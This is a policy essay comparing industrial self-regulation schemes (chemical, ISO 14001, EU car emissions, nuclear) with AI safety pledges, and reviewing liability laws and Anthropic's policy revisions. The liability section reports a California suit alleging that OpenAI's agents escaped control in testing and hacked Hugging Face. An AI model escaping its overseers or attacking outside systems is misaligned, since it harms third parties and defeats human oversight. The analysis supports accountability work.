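American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members in industries the public distrusts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to join Responsible Care.

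The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each member company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year and sent it to the association, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

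Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three ways voluntary industry schemes can go wrong. Heavy polluters may join to hide behind other members' good reputation. Members may sign the code and then do little. Companies may also free ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation while leaving others to pay for it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and branch of the industry, and measured how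 far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

Companies that polluted heavily for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully report large cuts. But improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

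### Allowing for who joins

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may differ from non-members before they join (self-selection). A heavily polluting company might improve quickly after joining because it still has cheap changes to make, or slowly because its plants are hard to clean. Either way, someone who simply compared members with non-members would wrongly attribute the difference to the scheme.

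To deal with this, King and Lenox first compared companies while adjusting for size, earlier emissions, public visibility and how far they specialised in chemicals. They then used a model that compares each company with its own past. This removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies, but it can detect an effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. In this model, the slower improvement among members was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed that improvement.

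Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for something that would push a company to join the Responsible Care programme without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. If plants that became members for such reasons then cut their pollution faster than similar non-member plants, the programme would be the cause. The method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana.

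Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year among members and by only 2.6 per cent among non-members. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants and corrected for the decision to join, members had not reduced pollution relative to non-members. In a few versions of the analysis, membership raised pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. The published paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and estimated the increase at 15.1 per cent.

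Responsible Care may have done more to reduce accidents. The same two researchers studied accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) lists that paper among the studies that found an improvement. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow release of chemicals may do neither, so companies had more reason of their own to prevent explosions.

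### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited both headquarters and plants.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. They also corrected for self-selection in much the same way as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The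 effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were certifying companies' management systems. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in an earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. Nobody set the level of pollution the system had to achieve, so a company could pass an honest audit and keep polluting as before.

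Other explanations are possible. By 2002 government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so there was less left for a voluntary scheme to add. Companies also had three years' notice of the audits, and any plants that improved early would have reduced the measured effect of certification. The studies cannot separate these explanations, and certification may have had an effect they did not detect.

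### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, in 1996. To receive a certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan, make named people responsible and have a way to correct problems. Certified plants undergo a new audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not set limits on pollution.

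In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American plants subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as breaking a rule, but not how much the plant emitted.

Potoski and Prakash handled self-selection in two steps. They first estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate, using facts such as its size, past violations and number of inspections. Frequently inspected plants were more likely to seek one, and plants with middling records were more likely to do so than plants that always or never obeyed the rules. The researchers then compared compliance at certified and uncertified plants, adjusting for these differences and for unmeasured traits that might affect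 both the decision to certify and later behaviour.

They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent breaking the rules by about 25 days a year. Certified plants broke the rules 11.4 per cent of the time and other plants 12.5 per cent, a difference of only about four days a year. The other 21 or so days depend on the model's adjustment. The adjustment may be right, because plants that attract many inspections would probably have done worse than average without a certificate. The averages themselves are slightly suspect, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent as the average for all plants, which is impossible if the 96 per cent without certificates averaged 12.5.

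A companion study of pollution itself, Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, in a sample of over 3,000. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and her co-authors, however, cites a study by King and others that found no correlation between certification and lower emissions. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found that certification reduced on-site releases only at the most polluting tenth of factories making transport equipment, and did not reduce off-site releases.

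ISO 14001 appears to work better than the chemical industry's certification, even though the industry modelled its scheme on ISO 14001. One difference is that ISO plants volunteered for audits, while chemical companies had to accept them or leave their trade association. Managers who volunteer may already intend to fix their plants, and statistical adjustments cannot fully account for that intention. If so, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 comes from improvements its members already planned to make. Audits may also be better at catching forgotten permits and missed paperwork than at reducing pollution, which would explain why the clearest result concerns legal compliance.

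### The European car makers' agreement

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised a result that everyone could measure: its members' new cars sold in the European Union would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars in 1995 was about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean makers later promised to reach the same level by 2009.

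The association and the Commission reported jointly on progress every year. From 2000, an EU law also required governments to collect emissions figures for newly registered cars. The agreement had an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, but no penalty for missing either that or the final target. The Commission said it would consider proposing a law if the industry failed.

The table gives the official average for all new cars sold in the EU, whose membership grew over the period.

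| Year | Grams of CO2 per kilometre | Target for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | |
| 2004 | 163 | |
| 2008 | 154 | 140, voluntary |
| 2010 | 140 | |
| 2015 | 120 | 130, legally binding |

By 2008 the average had fallen by 32 grams, about 70 per cent of the 46 needed. Not all of that reduction was due to the agreement, because buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre, and several governments taxed diesel fuel lightly.

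The shortfall was visible years ahead. Emissions fell by about 2.6 grams a year between 1995 and 2004, and would then have had to fall by nearly 6 grams a year to reach the 2008 target of 140 grams. The industry still appeared to be on course because ACEA had met its interim target for 2003, which was 165 to 170 grams. Steady progress from 186 grams in 1995 to the 2008 target would have brought emissions down to about 158 grams by 2003.

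In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target, and in December it proposed a law. The law, which the EU adopted in April 2009, set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that exceeded its target by 5 grams would owe €235 for every car it sold.

This history can be read as a failure of monitoring, because the industry missed its target even though it and the Commission published figures for almost a decade. The promise covered the average of all ACEA's members, so a company could sell heavier cars and hope that the others would make up the difference. No particular company had to act when the figures were bad. The law took full effect seven years after the voluntary target was due.

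The other reading is that monitoring supplied the evidence for the law. Legislators had an accepted unit, a record of what the industry had achieved, and proof that the voluntary promise had not been enough. Car makers could hardly dispute figures they had helped to report. The law also kept the same laboratory test and unit, which avoided a long argument about how to measure emissions.

The second reading is more persuasive about the monitoring, and the first about the agreement. The reports showed the shortfall in time, but nobody had decided in advance what would happen if they were bad. Legislators also didn't need a voluntary promise to get the figures, since an EU law already required governments to collect them. The agreement may have delayed regulation. The EU had previously aimed for 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, which was stricter than the law it later passed. A better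 agreement would have set the 2003 target at 158 grams and committed the Commission to proposing a law the following year if the industry missed it.

Official car emissions fell about twice as fast after 2008 as before. High fuel prices, recession and new taxes on polluting cars contributed, so not all of the faster fall was due to the law. Some of the fall also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 cars emitted about 10 per cent more on the road than in the official test, and by 2015 about 40 per cent more. The threat of a fine gives manufacturers a strong reason to improve their test results, which they may be able to do without building cleaner cars.

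### What went with better results

The nuclear industry offers a contrast with Responsible Care. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that found the institute very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its members were few, and they competed less than chemical companies because the government regulated their business. The government's nuclear regulator could also act on the institute's findings. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

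| Scheme | What members promised | Who checked | What could follow a shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care to 2004 | Management practices | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, which the association had never used | No faster cuts in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | A certified management system | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate or membership | No discernible further effect |
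| ISO 14001 | A certified management system | Usually outside auditors | Loss of certificate | Better legal compliance; mixed evidence on pollution |
| Car makers' agreement | An average of 140 grams by 2008 | The industry and the Commission | A possible new law | About 70 per cent of the promised cut |
| Nuclear institute | Safe operation | Inspectors from the industry's institute | Action by the regulator | Fewer risks, according to Rees |

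Responsible Care had outside checking after 2005 and showed no further improvement, so outside checking alone does not explain which schemes succeeded. The better results came where a regulator with legal powers was already watching the members. Plants had to obey clean air laws with or without an ISO certificate, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would work if those laws were weaker. King similarly wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. He added that they tend to have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

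It also matters what the checkers examine. Certifiers who inspected management systems could not tell the public whether pollution was falling, but the car makers' reports showed exactly how far the industry was behind. It may also matter who pays the checkers. Companies seeking certificates usually hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced many false readings.

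Some schemes can also benefit their members without doing much for the public. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up a new institution to regulate itself. If joining protects a company from its rivals' bad publicity, the company can gain from membership without changing its own emissions.

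### How far the evidence applies to AI

Researchers can add up pollution by weight and compare it between plants, but they have no such unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. An AI company could report the number of tests it ran or the share of dangerous requests its model refused, but doubling the number of tests might not reduce the risk at all. The car makers' experience shows that even measurements in a good unit can be misleading once companies learn to perform well on the test.

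The chemical industry also had enough companies for a statistical comparison. About 1,400 of the companies King and Lenox studied were outside Responsible Care when it began, so the researchers could see what happened without the programme. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and most of them have signed at least one of the same pledges. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect of signing by comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The chemical industry also had some of the most detailed public reporting in the United States, and King and Lenox warned that studies like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

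However, having few members may make an AI scheme easier to run. A free rider is easier to spot among six companies than among 160. King and Lenox also cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. The nuclear institute also had few members, but they were not competing to sell a better product.

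AI technology also changes much faster than car technology did. Car makers worked towards the same target for ten years with engines that changed gradually, so annual reports were frequent enough to show that they were behind. An AI company might release several new models between annual reports, each with abilities that the previous year's tests did not cover. Its targets would need revising far more often, and each revision would give it a chance to weaken them.

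These differences make the successes harder for AI companies to repeat than the failures. ISO 14001 and the nuclear institute relied on regulators who could already inspect and punish, and most AI pledges have no such regulator behind them. Self-assessment did not speed up pollution cuts in the chemical industry, even though the government published each plant's emissions every year. An AI company that assesses itself has less reason to be strict, because outsiders have no comparable figures for checking its account.

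## Legal liability for false statements and for broken published policies

A company that is not liable for missing a promise may still be penalized for lying about it, and a legislature can make the promise a legal duty. Suppose a company promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 March but has no contract with one on 1 April. Its legal position depends on what it says next and on where it made the promise.

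| What happens | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The company reports that it missed the date | No liability |
| The company reports that it signed a contract on time | Liability for a false statement |
| The company admits the miss, but the promise was part of a safety framework that a statute requires it to follow | Liability for the shortfall |

A company that admits it failed to keep an ordinary promise is safe from liability only if it made the promise honestly. A promise implies that its maker intends to keep it, so a company that promised to hire an auditor without intending to hire one misled people from the start, but outsiders would struggle to prove what its managers intended.

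Whether a broken commitment is a false statement also depends on its tense. "We will hire an auditor by 31 March" states a plan, which may fail. "An outside auditor reviews every model we use" describes current practice, so it becomes false as soon as one model goes without a review. If a company leaves that sentence on its website after the reviews stop, it is making a false statement, even if it publishes nothing new.

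### Deceiving consumers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, it must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

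A false claim to have hired an auditor is plainly misleading, but it may not be material, because someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may not care who audits the company behind it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, although a company can dispute that presumption.

Precise claims are the easiest to challenge. Zoom, the video-calling company, advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people on a call can access its contents. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and Zoom settled. If Zoom had said only that it "takes security seriously", the keys would have been weak evidence of deception. Lawyers call such statements puffery, meaning claims too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

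The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order against repeating the conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It did not say whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC later subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relaying an unnamed source, reports that the subpoenas ask for documents about security incidents and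 safeguards and for some marketing materials. The FTC could then compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer protection laws. The central allegation, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

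California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to safety commitments because it concerns how OpenAI tests its models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

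The alleged assurance of "constant oversight" would be easier to test than the one of "strict controls" because it is more exact. OpenAI's logs might show whether anyone was watching during the two and a half days that the attack on Hugging Face allegedly lasted, but the parties could argue for a long time about which controls count as strict.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and that no court has ruled on either claim. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted one for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI reportedly admitted losing control of agents in testing, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.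 The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the alleged misconduct, and either could matter far more.

The suit could also produce evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while OpenAI denies stonewalling. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that such demands could give a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that the public benefits only if the parties do not settle before trial.

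### Misleading investors

Investors can also sue over false statements, but they generally have to prove more than the FTC does. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, and did so knowingly or, in most courts, recklessly. They must also show that they relied on the statement when buying or selling shares, and lost money because of it. A false claim about an auditor might meet all these tests if the share price fell when the truth came out.

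Companies face a stricter rule when they first sell shares to the public. Buyers in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company intended to mislead them. An AI company preparing to go public therefore has a strong reason to check every safety claim in that document.

Vague wording protects companies here as well. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them about the company's ethics. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2017 because setting out how people should behave is not the same as claiming that everyone does. A safety framework full of phrases such as "we aim to" and "we are committed to" could get the same protection.

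The coal company Massey Energy weakened its legal position by publishing figures. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that it had misreported its injury rate while praising its safety record. In 2012, a judge allowed their case to proceed. An AI company that reports a 99 per cent refusal rate similarly gives investors a specific claim they could try to prove false, so its lawyers may advise against publishing it.

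### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires some AI companies to follow their own published policies. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

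Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

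The law does not require a particular approach to any of these. A company could describe its use of outside assessors by writing that it consults them "where appropriate". If it instead promises in its framework to hire an auditor by 31 March, missing that date could cost it up to $1 million.

The company must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which would let an investigator compare it with the published version.

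The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake about a new model's abilities should not lead to a penalty.

Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty clause names only large ones. Only the attorney general, not members of the public, can sue for the penalties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

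SB 53 could encourage dishonesty because its maximum penalty is the same, $1 million, for breaking a framework and for lying about it. If the attorney general always sought the maximum, a company that admitted breaking its framework would pay $1 million, while one that lied about it and was caught would pay $2 million, $1 million for each violation. Lying would therefore cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 50 per cent. If the maximum for a false statement were $10 million instead, lying would cost less only when that chance was below about 9 per cent.

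Actual penalties depend on the severity of the violation, and a company that lied would also damage its reputation. Even so, the legislature could have encouraged candour by setting higher penalties for lies than for breaches. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

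### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The state amended it to follow California's law closely, with some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

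SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier version would have required one every year from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses audits. A required audit would be most useful for checking promises about internal conduct, since under SB 53 the attorney general may not learn that a developer failed to follow a procedure unless an employee reports it or something goes wrong.

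Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, while companies that don't sign have to show it by other means.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and send it to the EU's AI Office along with a report on each covered model. The public may see only summaries, so the AI Office is much better placed than outsiders to check whether a company kept these promises.

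| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| EU AI Act, which the code helps companies follow | In force for these models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

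The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for giving it misleading information or for failing to control risks.

### Weaker promises or more believable reports

A law that penalises companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less, as the earlier model showed. A company can also make its commitments vaguer. For example, it could replace "Two outside organisations will test every model for 20 working days", which exposes it to a penalty each time it releases a model, with "We involve outside testers as appropriate", which carries almost no risk of one.

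There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect. Anthropic moved some of its commitments into non-binding goals in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, and reviewers found in July that several companies had weakened their promises. The timing is consistent with the effect, but Anthropic had also found its capability levels hard to apply, and competition gave every company a reason to weaken its commitments. A penalty of $1 million seems too small to explain much of the change.

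Lawmakers could limit the problem by setting minimum content for the frameworks, such as the names of the outside testers, how long tests last and which results delay a release. Companies would lose some freedom to adapt their methods, which matters because tests in this field go out of date quickly.

An objection published with *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on false statements may lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether, because silence is safer than a statement a court might find misleading. This is a real concern for interviews and blog posts, where employees' frank remarks can be valuable. It is less serious for the reports SB 53 requires, since a company that leaves out required information also breaks the law. The good-faith exception should reassure some speakers, though cautious lawyers may still tell them to keep quiet.

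Despite these drawbacks, liability can benefit honest companies by making their reports more credible. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 60 have hired an auditor and say so, and 30 others falsely say the same. Only 67 per cent of these claims are true. If the threat of a penalty reduces the number of false claims to five, 92 per cent are true.

The benefit depends on somebody being able to detect lies. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report a violation to the attorney general and letting them sue a company that retaliates, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing serious safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a false claim would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

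Companies may sometimes want the added credibility. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. OpenAI may have hoped that a stronger law would restore trust, or that supporting one would give it more influence over the terms.

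On balance, penalties for false statements look easier to justify than penalties for breaking a self-written policy. A company can avoid penalties for false statements by telling the truth, which is what outsiders need from it, but it can avoid penalties for breaking its policy by promising nothing definite, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

### Voluntary standards in negligence cases

A voluntary promise can also affect a lawsuit after someone has been hurt. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it, and so caused the injury. Missing the auditor deadline would not be enough, because the delay alone does not injure anyone.

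Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can therefore affect how courts judge a developer. If most developers have outsiders test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, and experts agree that this is sensible, a developer that skips the tests will find it harder to defend itself in court after a cyberattack. A company can face this difficulty even if it never signed a pledge.

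Common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, and a court can demand more. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeal court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If AI companies all weakened their safeguards, they could not count on common practice as a defence.

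A company's own policy usually carries less weight than industry practice. Courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules, but they are reluctant to treat those rules as the legal standard. Doing so could make a company with demanding rules liable for conduct that the law permits from a less careful rival, which would give the company a reason to weaken its rules.

Negligence law has the advantage that a company cannot escape it just by deleting a promise. But a claim may take years, and the injured person has to link the harm to a particular failure. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, the developer would argue that the criminal was responsible, or that the criminal could have found the same information elsewhere.

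### Trading oversight for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using the fear of such lawsuits to persuade developers to accept oversight. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. If a developer chose to submit to one of these bodies, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it under tort law, which includes negligence.

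Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He wants several private bodies to compete, so they can try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use internally, because rules tied to a particular kind of model go out of date quickly. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

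Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If oversight costs a company $20 million a year and it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $50 million, it gains by joining. If courts rarely hold developers responsible and it expects to pay only $5 million, it has no financial reason to join. The proposal therefore works best where negligence law is already a serious threat.

The most doubtful feature of Ball's proposal is competition between the private bodies. A body that needs developers as customers has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did when the plants they inspected chose and paid them. Ball recognises that competition could lower standards and proposes safeguards, including government oversight of the bodies. Assigning developers to bodies at random would do more to reduce the incentive for leniency, but it would also end most of the competition he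 wants.

Victims would bear part of the cost. Someone injured by a criminal who misused a certified developer's model could still sue the criminal, who may have no money, but could not sue the developer. The oversight would need to improve public safety enough to justify taking away that claim.

Ball would keep liability under consumer protection and civil rights laws, so a developer that joined and then lied to customers about its safeguards could still face a deception case.

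## Revising or withdrawing a commitment

A company can avoid almost any recorded shortfall by revising its commitment first. For example, if it promised to have an outside auditor by 31 March and still has none on 30 March, it can move the deadline to 30 September. Critics will then have no shortfall to record on 1 April, and the company can move the deadline again in September.

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, so a company that could never revise its commitments would have to keep running tests that its own staff thought useless. It would also have a reason to promise very little.

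### Correction, weakening, replacement and exit

| Kind of change | Effect | Example with the auditor promise |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes a mistake and demands at least as much | The company adds that a subsidiary does not count as an outside auditor |
| Weakening | Demands less | It moves the deadline to 30 September |
| Replacement | Swaps in a different promise | It drops the audit and promises a public report every six months |
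| Exit | Ends the promise | It deletes the promise |

A promise can also lapse without any announced change, as critics fear is happening to Sam Altman's pledge on evaluators.

Some changes are hard to classify even in good faith. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The extension may well have been a correction, but it also halved how often the company had to test. Anthropic handled the record properly by reporting the late tests as a shortfall under the old rule.

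### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safeguards they required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

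The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its commitments substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic also wrote that it would not be acceptable for its own models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and in March 2025 Anthropic still opened the policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers understandably thought the promise was firmer than it was.

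Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with version 2.2, which it replaced.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pause if a model needs stricter security that is not yet in place | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk | Weakening |
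| Models that already exist | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if even temporary safeguards are inadequate | No equivalent clause | Exit |
| Rivals without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic keeps its current protections regardless, but only recommends the strongest ones for the whole industry | Replacement |
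| Reports | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones | Replacement |
| Outside review | A yearly check of whether it followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of some risk reports | Strengthening |
| Changes to the policy | Publish before they take effect | Publish on or before the day they take effect | Weakening |

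Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

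Williams and Freund reply that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act. They expect much less attention for a report in which a company admits an unacceptable risk while defending the model's release. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any reports. In their view, Anthropic could have kept more firm promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

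They nevertheless came to view the new version more favourably as they studied it, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, which is a good reason to revise a promise before breaking it.

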